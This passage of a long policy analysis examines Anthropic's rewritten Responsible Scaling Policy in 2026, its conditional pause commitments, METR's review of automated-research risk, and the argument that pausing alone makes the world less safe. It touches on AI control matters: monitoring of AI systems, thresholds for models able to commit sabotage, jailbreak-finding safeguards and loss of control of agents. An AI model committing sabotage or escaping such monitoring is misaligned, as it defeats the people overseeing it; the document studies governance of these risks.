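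### Version 3.0 and the split between plans and recommendations

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, presenting the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic acknowledged that it was dropping its earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argued that a careful company that paused alone might leave the world less safe. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

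Anthropic divided its policy into what it planned to do regardless of its rivals' actions and what it thought every frontier developer should do. It listed the two side by side for each capability threshold. The table gives the main points from version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
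| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to an attack | Make the same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers |
| AI systems in a position to commit sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
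| Automated AI research | Attempt ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, test alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The recommendations are much more demanding. For automated research, a developer would have to prevent even its chief executive from using the company's models to cause a catastrophe. For this threshold and the one for novel weapons, the developer would probably need security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop most of the ordinary hacking operations of the most capable states.

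Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for novel weapons. On automated research, it expects to lead the industry but says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

The rewrite also dropped version 2.2's requirement that the risk be below an acceptable level before Anthropic proceeds. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Under that standard, a company could conclude that its model posed a serious danger and still release it, because it expected large benefits or because rivals' models posed the same danger.

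### When Anthropic still has to delay

Anthropic retained some promises to delay in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three scenarios. Two of them apply only if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is competing with companies that have one. Anthropic uses that phrase only for a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first scenario, Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has developed or will soon develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as necessary until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

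In the second, Anthropic's competitors have strong safety measures. This case applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable frontier model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection for its own highly capable models, and delay as necessary until it does.

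The third, "general upleveling", applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

Suppose that Anthropic has trained a model that it cannot show to be safe. Whether Appendix A requires a delay depends on the circumstances:

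| Situation | Does Appendix A require a delay? |
|---|---|
| The model can automate AI research, and clearly no rival is close | Yes, until Anthropic can show that the risk is contained or has lost its significant lead |
| The model can automate AI research, and every close rival can show that its own risk is contained | Yes, until Anthropic's protection is as good as theirs |
| The model can automate AI research, and one close rival is careful but another is careless | No |
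| The model can automate AI research, and Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are | Not automatically, because Anthropic uses its best judgement |
| The model could help create a novel biological weapon but cannot automate AI research | No |

The third row describes the case Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy, and it may be the most dangerous. Several companies would have very powerful models, at least one would be careless, and Anthropic would have no obligation to stop.

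As the fourth row shows, the policy has moved far from an ordinary escape clause. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic's promise applied unless the company found that another developer was acting dangerously, so the promise still held if Anthropic did not know. Under Appendix A, Anthropic must delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Companies keep much of their research secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to say whether a scenario applies.

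In the last row, Anthropic would still have to follow its own plan for novel weapons and apply strong protections to more uses of the model. But it would not have to meet the stricter standard it recommends to the industry, or delay until it did.

Even when Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must delay only while its lead remains significant, a term the policy does not define. Suppose it leads by four months and considers anything over one month significant. If it stops work and its nearest rival continues at the same pace, its obligation ends after about three months, whether or not the model has become safer.

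Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause where Appendix A does not apply. It added in version 3.1 of its policy that it might do so, and in version 3.4 it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve the safety of its models.

### What stayed binding

Anthropic's clearest commitment on safeguards that does not depend on rivals is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections over time, though it may change the details. The protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and must be at least as robust as the ones Anthropic first used. They also include controls on which trusted users can avoid those classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights.

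Anthropic no longer publishes a list of controls it must have in place for later thresholds. It found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. It still uses the term ASL for the protections it already has.

Most of the other commitments concern procedure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers it assesses, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and the reasons for going ahead. It must also discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report. It can therefore change a safeguard without breaking the policy if it tracks and reports the change, though it says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

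Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report and decide what to do next. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its directors. Anthropic must also describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is more scrutiny than the 2024 footnote required, but Anthropic does not have to remain safer than its rivals, whereas OpenAI would under its own clause.

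Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its progress openly. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it missed it.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an internal way of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the reward programmes it ran between April and September.

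This is an improvement in safeguards, and the deadline may well have helped. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. If Anthropic had missed the goal, it would have had to report the failure, but the policy would not have required it to hold back a model.

### The revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The revisions redefined two capability thresholds, and most of the other changes affected who could check the company's work.

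| Version | Main changes to the commitments |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Stated that Anthropic might pause outside the Appendix A scenarios, and changed how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 (26 May) | Revised when Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a new model's risks |
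| 3.4 (8 July) | Required Anthropic to disclose that it had made redactions, and let it limit the full report to 200 or more employees |

Version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny. Until then, Anthropic had to arrange a full external review only if a report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. Before version 3.4, Anthropic also promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Most of them now receive a version with minimal redactions, which makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer people able to tell whether the company has hidden something important.

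METR tested the new system in the autumn, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report and saw a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

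Zinner (2026) explained in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported progress accelerating by less than a factor of two, the level at which the threshold applies. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' wider study and thought that it now looked as if the threshold had been crossed.

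METR's review shows that outsiders with access can find something that readers of the public report would miss. The arrangement was still limited, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

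This brought Appendix A closer to use but did not clearly require a delay. Anthropic did not name the future models or say when it expected them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a highly capable model is imminent. Even if one is, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that its rivals are far behind or strong evidence that they are all careful. Under version 2.2, reaching a threshold would have required specified safeguards regardless of what rivals were doing, unless Anthropic used the footnote.

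Amodei said Anthropic had "proactively" undertaken the training delay it announced on 30 November, and the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he hoped to formalise the company's latest voluntary steps over time.

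Version 3.4 appears to have remained the current policy, since Zinner was still citing it on 12 November. Anthropic had said in its prospectus, however, that it was considering another update. The update would aim to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic did not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

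### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had gone back on its word, citing what its staff had told him about the policy. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, replied that the policy had always been open to revision.

What Anthropic published gives some support to both views. The company called the policy a commitment, and as late as May 2025 it put the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards in the first sentence. But it revised the policy openly from the start, and says it always intended the policy to be a "living document". On the written record, Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than breaking it, because it changed the pause commitment before any case arose in which it admitted that the commitment required a pause.

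That does not fully answer Habryka. Someone deciding whether to work for a company, or to defend it to lawmakers, may rely on what its staff say as well as its documents. If an employee said that Anthropic would stop when its safeguards were not ready, the listener would not have understood that the company might change the rule instead. Outsiders can't check those conversations, so it is hard to know how many people received such assurances or how firm they were.

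Karnofsky's reply also raises a problem for every policy of this kind. If a company can always revise a promise, the promise constrains the company only to the extent that revising it would hurt the company. Anthropic's board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish them. But it may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

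thezvi, the pen name of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, was a persistent critic of how much Anthropic asks outsiders to take on trust. In thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he valued the company's Risk Reports, which often contain alarming or embarrassing information, but doubted that anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company could not game. He pointed out that Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, so the policy it presents to the public is not the same as the one it wrote for the law. He also saw no explanation of how Amodei would come to realise that Anthropic could not build AI safely, as he would have to before keeping his promise to stop.

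The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was at first negative about version 3.0 but later viewed it more favourably. There is a reasonable case for that change of mind. If Anthropic would never have paused while careless rivals caught up, the old promise was falsely reassuring, and lawmakers who believed it may have seen less need for rules. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish its reasoning regularly, and the METR review gave outsiders better evidence about automated research than they had under the old policy.

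The favourable view is weaker if Anthropic might have kept its old promise. A public commitment to pause gives employees and directors something to cite when a launch is near, even if the company is tempted to ignore the commitment. Anthropic's staff can now cite a Risk Report, but that report may already include a judgement that the benefits justify the risk.

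## Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise to pause was that a careful developer could make a catastrophe more likely by stopping while its rivals continued. This argument could be right in some circumstances, but a company could also use it to excuse almost any release. Whether it is right depends largely on how much the careful company's presence reduces the danger from its rivals, which is very hard to measure.

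### The argument from competition

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. A developer that stops while the others continue falls behind.
3. Less careful developers then set the pace.
4. The developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and its influence on rivals and governments.
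5. Stopping alone can therefore leave the world less safe than continuing carefully.

Anthropic makes much the same case in the introduction to its policy, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in February 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, as Futurism reported. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

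Dario Amodei has also applied the argument to countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also wrote that building it too fast was reckless, and wanted the industry to slow down.

Semafor reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body found major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown.

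The escape clause in OpenAI's policy relies on part of the same argument. In September Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier". All three leaders have therefore supported some kind of slowdown, but they object to slowing down alone.

### A model with two developers

Suppose, using invented figures, that over some period developer A's models have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, developer B's have a 3 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither developer's models cause one is 0.99 × 0.97, or 96.03 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.97 per cent.

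If A stops, its own contribution disappears and the total risk is whatever B's figure then becomes:

| How B responds when A stops | B's risk, and so the total | Change from 3.97% |
|---|---|---|
| Takes more care, because it feels less pressure | 2% | Down 1.97 points |
| Carries on as before | 3% | Down 0.97 points |
| Becomes slightly more dangerous | 3.5% | Down 0.47 points |
| Becomes much more dangerous | 5% | Up 1.03 points |

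The total risk rises only if B's risk rises by more than 0.97 percentage points, almost a third of its original level. More generally, if A's risk is *a* and B's is *b*, A's stopping makes the world less safe only if B's risk rises by more than *a*(1 − *b*).

The argument therefore works only if A's leaving makes B more dangerous. It isn't enough for B, the less careful company, to take the lead, because B was already building dangerous models and the total already included its 3 per cent. B could become more dangerous if A's customers moved to B and their money paid for larger models, if B had been copying A's safeguards, or if A had been persuading governments to regulate B.

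The result also depends on how dangerous A is. If A's new model had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in B's risk would make stopping a mistake. If A's risk were 5 per cent, B's would have to rise by 4.85 points. A company can therefore make the argument against stopping most easily while its own models are fairly safe. Once it has crossed a red line, it has to show that it restrains its rivals much more.

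The model treats stopping as all or nothing, but a company could withhold a dangerous model from customers and keep studying it. Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's essay, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would lose revenue, and perhaps some influence, but it could still do safety research on its best model. Competition is therefore a weaker argument against withholding deployment than against halting development.

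### How far ahead are the leaders?

A company with a long lead can stop for a while without losing its position. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He led the rewrite and was in a good position to judge, but he did not name the companies or say how many months behind they were.

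In a September 2026 commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, that others would struggle to catch up, and that China was too far behind to threaten the West's lead. This was also an impression rather than a measurement. But if it is right, a pause by Anthropic would first give the lead to OpenAI. To justify not pausing, Anthropic would then have to show that OpenAI would be more dangerous without a close competitor, which is harder than showing that a careless developer exists somewhere.

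The length of the stop matters as much as the size of the lead. Karnofsky was thinking of a very long stop. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its next models against state-backed thieves, as people understood the old policy to require, without pausing development "potentially for years" or slowing it about as much. Any company would fall behind in that time. But a company with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks, the minimum delay that Anthropic announced in November, and still be ahead if its rivals kept to the same pace. Competition is therefore a poor reason to refuse a short delay, though it is a good reason to avoid promising to wait as long as it takes.

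### How quickly do rivals copy?

If rivals make progress partly by copying the leader, they will also slow down when the leader stops. Fast copying therefore gives the argument less support than it seems to, even though it means that a developer's lead will not last.

A rival can use a leader's published research, steal its model weights, or train a model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has backed stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, along with limits on chip exports, because he does not want China to overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown.

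Oliver Habryka, who accused Anthropic of breaking its word, made a related point in the comments on Karnofsky's post. When people told him it was important to beat China, he replied that China would just steal the weights of any really powerful model. If he is right, when a careful developer builds such a model, a less careful one gets it too. In the two-developer example, B's risk might then fall when A stopped, because B would have nothing to steal.

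Developers have also begun to share less. Hassabis blamed commercial pressure in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He thought it was a shame, though he also thought slower progress might be good. Secrecy should make leads last longer, so a leading company could pause with less risk of being overtaken. But it may also keep safety research from reaching other companies, and a careful company's research protects the public much less if no other company uses it.

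### Would a public stop change anyone's mind?

No leading developer has yet stopped long enough to show how rivals and governments would respond. Amodei's September 2026 essay provides some evidence, though in it he only called for the whole industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic.

Other companies responded quickly. Altman promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Hassabis wrote that "the direction is correct", according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. But these responses required little of the companies, and neither included a promise to delay a model.

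Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The American senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than Amodei, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a treaty between the United States and China. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, thought governments should listen when the companies themselves were asking for speed limits, though he also advises Anthropic.

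This suggests that one company's public commitment can influence its rivals when they give up little by matching it. It is weak evidence of what they would do if Anthropic stopped selling its best model, because they could then gain many more customers.

### Five developers with small shares

Companies often defend a release by pointing to its marginal risk, the risk their model adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one company's decision will change, but a bad basis for deciding whether the total risk is acceptable.

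Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If one stops, the total falls only to about 3.9 per cent. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by less than one percentage point. If they all continue for that reason, the public faces the full 4.9 per cent.

The reasoning also becomes more permissive as the number of developers grows:

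| Developers, each with a 1% risk | Total risk | Reduction if one stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.00 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.91 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.61 points |

A catastrophe is far more likely with fifty developers than with five, but each company adds less to the risk. Every developer in the table would pass a rule that allowed each company to add up to one percentage point of risk.

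The problem is worse when the models are substitutes for one another, because each company can say that its own model adds no risk, even though a terrorist would get no help if they all withheld their models. Substitution matters less for accidents, because a company that loses control of its AI agents causes harm that its rivals' models would not have caused. A company that cites its competitors therefore has a stronger case when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control.

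Anthropic says marginal analysis takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but its rivals could avoid them, and each rival can describe Anthropic's models in the same way. The policy partly guards against this, because Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

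This is a duty to explain, not a limit on the total. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, also argued that if a company can escape a costly pause by showing that its marginal risk is small, it has an incentive to claim that the risk is small even when it is large. They were writing about the escape clause in the old policy, and thought it better for Anthropic to drop the pause commitment openly than to keep it and rely on that clause.

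### A pause as a signal

A company that warns of danger while selling the product is easy to dismiss. If it gives up months of revenue, people have more reason to believe its warning. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal and could have spurred action on the problem of competition. They did not expect the same effect from a published report that called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway.

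In the two-developer example, a pause could lower B's figure if it led B to take more care or led a government to require B to do so. The argument from competition covers only the ways B might become more dangerous.

Karnofsky replied that a company would probably have to stop before it could convince anyone else. He described a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that its model is safe, but cannot show most people that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in this zone to look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

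He also thought that the company in the lead is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down. Governments and rivals may listen to it because it is giving up a chance to win, but they may suspect that a company that has already fallen behind just wants the others to wait.

The grey zone is a good reason not to promise a long pause at the first sign of danger, but it is a weaker reason once the evidence is clear. OpenAI could show that its model Astra had broken into well-defended software, and a pause based on that would have been much easier to explain than one based on a biology quiz. The political climate has also changed since Karnofsky made his prediction in February 2026. By September the heads of several leading developers publicly favoured slowing down, so a company that paused might look less eccentric. Trump's reaction suggests that such a company might still fail to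 persuade the American government.

Offering a draw has a weakness too. The leader has the most to lose from one and can always find a reason to wait until its position is a little stronger. If it waits too long, it may lose the lead that would have made its offer credible.

Karnofsky thought that stopping alone could become the right choice, and he had written a private document about when it would be. But he had very little confidence that he could write reliable rules for this in advance. Habryka urged him to publish the document. Publishing it would not bind Anthropic, but it would let outsiders compare the company's later decisions with what one of its advisers had thought.

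### An excuse for everyone

Any company can say that a rival is worse. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more about their risks. A government can make the same argument about another country, as Trump did.

The two-developer example shows why the argument should not excuse every developer. If B stops, the total risk rises only if A's figure goes up by more than 2.97 percentage points, from 1 per cent to almost 4. To justify continuing, B would have to reduce A's risk by an unusually large amount, even though B is the less careful company. Applied honestly, the argument favours developers that are both safer than their rivals and able to make those rivals safer. But each company estimates its own figures, and few will conclude that they are the less careful one.

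Williams and Freund nevertheless thought the collective action problem was real, meaning that companies acting separately may all take risks they would avoid if they could act together. But they argued that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, a company that uses it to justify continuing should press hard for regulation, and they found Anthropic's efforts weaker than its own reasoning called for. Since they made that criticism in early 2026, Amodei's essays have proposed legislation and a slower pace, which partly answers it.

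Karnofsky had thought for some time that there was little political support for rules strict enough to keep the risks low. But the companies also influence that support, because lawmakers listen to what leading developers say is possible. A developer that keeps calling a pause unrealistic helps make one less likely.

### The speaker's interest

The argument that competition makes it unsafe to stop alone usually supports what a company would want to do anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company was preparing to go public and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and thought this was a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

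An argument can be right even if the person making it benefits from it. Williams and Freund, who do not run an AI company, accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning. Amodei's interests are also mixed, because a slower industry could help a company that is ahead, while a delay to its own next model could cost it money.

Anthropic's financial interest matters more when it estimates how dangerous a rival would have become if Anthropic had left the market. No one can observe that outcome, so Anthropic has to guess, and a high guess lets it keep selling its models. A disinterested person could make the same guess but would have no financial reason to prefer a high figure. An outside assessor would therefore help, even without better data than the company has.

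### Promises that depend on rivals

A possible middle course is a conditional commitment, in which a developer promises to stop if its rivals do. In the two-developer example, if B refuses, A carries on and the total risk stays at 3.97 per cent. If B agrees, both stop and the risk from their new models disappears. As long as each company can check what the other is doing, neither has to fear that the other will use the pause to overtake it.

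If two companies each promise to stop when the other stops, both can keep going forever without breaking their word. To start a pause, they need a common date or an agreed trigger, or one of them has to take a small first step. Anthropic took such a step when it promised access for outside evaluators, and OpenAI followed.

Whether conditional promises work also depends on what rivals want. In a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such races, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each is tempted to go ahead whatever the other does. A conditional promise can help because a company that goes ahead knows its rival will resume too. Karnofsky did not think the model fitted the AI industry, since some companies would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome it, so he seems to mean that these companies wouldn't want a joint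 pause either. If so, a conditional promise does not restrain them, though the careful company loses nothing by making it.

Suppose A and B agree that neither will train a model beyond a certain level of capability until it has adequate safeguards. To know whether B is keeping the agreement, A would have to find out:

- how capable B's best models are, including those it uses only internally or is still training
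- whether B has stopped the training run or is continuing it under another name
- whether B's safeguards work, since B could otherwise announce that they were ready and resume

A also has to learn these things in time. If it has a three-month lead and discovers a breach after one month, it can resume while it is still ahead, but if it takes four months to find out, B may already have overtaken it.

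Companies currently know much less than this about one another. Embedded evaluators could help, because they would have access similar to an employee's. Amodei thought they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following the practices it claimed to. An evaluator inside B could confirm to A that a run had stopped without revealing how B trains its models. But B would have to let the evaluator report to a competitor, which an ordinary safety review does not require.

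The companies also have to decide what to do when the evidence about a rival is unclear. One rule is that A must stay stopped until it can prove B is cheating, which gives B a reason to be secretive. Another is that A may continue until it has proof that B is holding back. This gives B a reason to be open if it wants A to stop, but it also lets A keep building whenever it knows too little. Anthropic chose the second rule in Appendix A of its policy. Karnofsky defended that choice, arguing that a promise to pause whenever evidence about rivals was missing could commit the company to a major sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea.

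## What other reasons do companies give for avoiding firm commitments?

Companies also argue that firm commitments pressure staff to conclude that a model is safe, set thresholds before anyone understands the danger, require safeguards that do not exist, and deprive people of useful models. These problems are real, but better drafting could reduce most of them. Critics think commercial pressure explains more of the companies' reluctance than any of these arguments. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has explained its reasons at unusual length.

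### Pressure to find that a model is safe

If a test result would stop a company from selling its best model, the people who interpret it have a reason to hope for a different one. Holden Karnofsky, who began working full-time on Anthropic's scaling policy in January 2025, saw this inside the company. He understood the old policy to require Anthropic to pause or slow down if it found that a model could greatly help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI research. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked such capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

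Karnofsky's account is fairly good evidence, because an insider has little reason to invent something that embarrasses his employer. But he also led the rewrite of the policy, and his account supports the case for that rewrite. Outsiders can't check whether the pressure changed any decision.

The pressure seems to depend on how much a finding would burden the company. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them, and it later said the burden had been reasonable. Anthropic was willing to be cautious when that meant adding filters and security controls it had already prepared, a much smaller burden than a pause lasting years.

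A company could therefore reduce the pressure by replacing one large penalty with several small ones. Suppose that crossing a single threshold delays a release by 100 days. An assessor who decides a borderline case in the company's favour saves it 100 days. If the policy instead has ten thresholds that each add ten days, the same decision saves only ten days, though a model that crosses all ten is still delayed by 100.

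Another remedy is to let someone outside the company decide. Karnofsky wanted any future regulation to resemble the American system for approving drugs, in which a company has to persuade an agency that its product is safe. Drug companies also lose money when a trial goes badly, but the agency keeps the consequences of a bad trial in place. Karnofsky answered that outside review of AI companies was still experimental, though he saw credible candidates for the job.

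Events since the rewrite fit his account but do not prove it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. This may have been easier to admit because meeting the threshold no longer clearly required a delay. But METR had published a critical review five days earlier, and Anthropic made the announcement in a share prospectus, where leaving out an important fact can lead to lawsuits. Either the review or the risk of lawsuits could have prompted the same announcement under the old policy.

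### Thresholds written too early

Anthropic has had to correct several of its early rules. In 2024 it downgraded its original threshold for autonomous replication, so that crossing it would only prompt further tests. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. If it had been unable to change the rule, it might have spent months guarding against a danger it no longer considered serious.

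The sixfold safety buffer, which Anthropic dropped in the same revision, had a different fault. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, so it would work only if dangerous abilities grew fairly predictably with it. A sixfold buffer would give no warning of an ability that appeared suddenly after a threefold increase, and it would hold back harmless models if the ability developed very slowly.

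Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level in advance, because models improve faster in some areas than in others. By November 2026 it had announced that it met the threshold for AI research, but it still judged its released models to be below the threshold for novel weapons. A company in that position would be hard to place on a single scale of safety levels.

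All three changes removed a constraint, and Anthropic decided for itself that each constraint had been a mistake. It also added thresholds in 2024 and 2025. Early thresholds can last. In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra using the definition of Critical cyber capability it had published in April 2025. The definition may have remained useful because it describes attacks that a model can carry out, rather than a test score or an amount of computing power.

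A mistake in an early commitment can be slow to correct. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. When he first promoted scaling policies, he had not expected them to be so hard for a company to revise. He also warned that people who think a rule is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose.

This is a good reason to plan for revisions, but a company can still have a firm threshold in the meantime. It could promise to keep each threshold in force until a new one replaces it, and never to apply a looser rule to a model it has already started training. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under such a promise, that model would still have had to meet the earlier standard.

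### Safeguards that nobody can yet supply

A policy may require protection that no company knows how to provide. The usual example is protecting model weights from the most capable states. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professional hackers looking for easy opportunities, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and dishonest insiders. Level 4 covers the most capable states' ordinary operations, and level 5 covers their top-priority operations.

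When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it quoted RAND's judgement that security level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A state can recruit employees and exploit software flaws that nobody else has found. A reader of Karnofsky's post pointed out that a company with millions of customers also has to keep copies of its weights in many data centres connected to the internet.

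Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds requiring protection against states within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could prepare either by attempting long-shot projects that would probably waste resources, or by improving security gradually and hoping that the requirement would not apply soon.

Karnofsky thought the policy had worked much better when its targets were achievable. Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters against jailbreaks largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks. Many teams with other priorities then had to help run the filters, deal with customers whose legitimate requests the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without a very similar policy.

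The results for security were mixed. Some staff thought ASL-3 required stopping even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thought Anthropic would probably have met it without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. He worried that this effort had displaced ordinary, less exciting security work.

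RAND called level 5 impossible, but Williams and Freund equated the old policy's next security standard with level 4, so RAND's judgement supports Anthropic less than it appears to. Karnofsky's account suggests that level 4 may also have been out of reach within two years, but the quotation does not show that.

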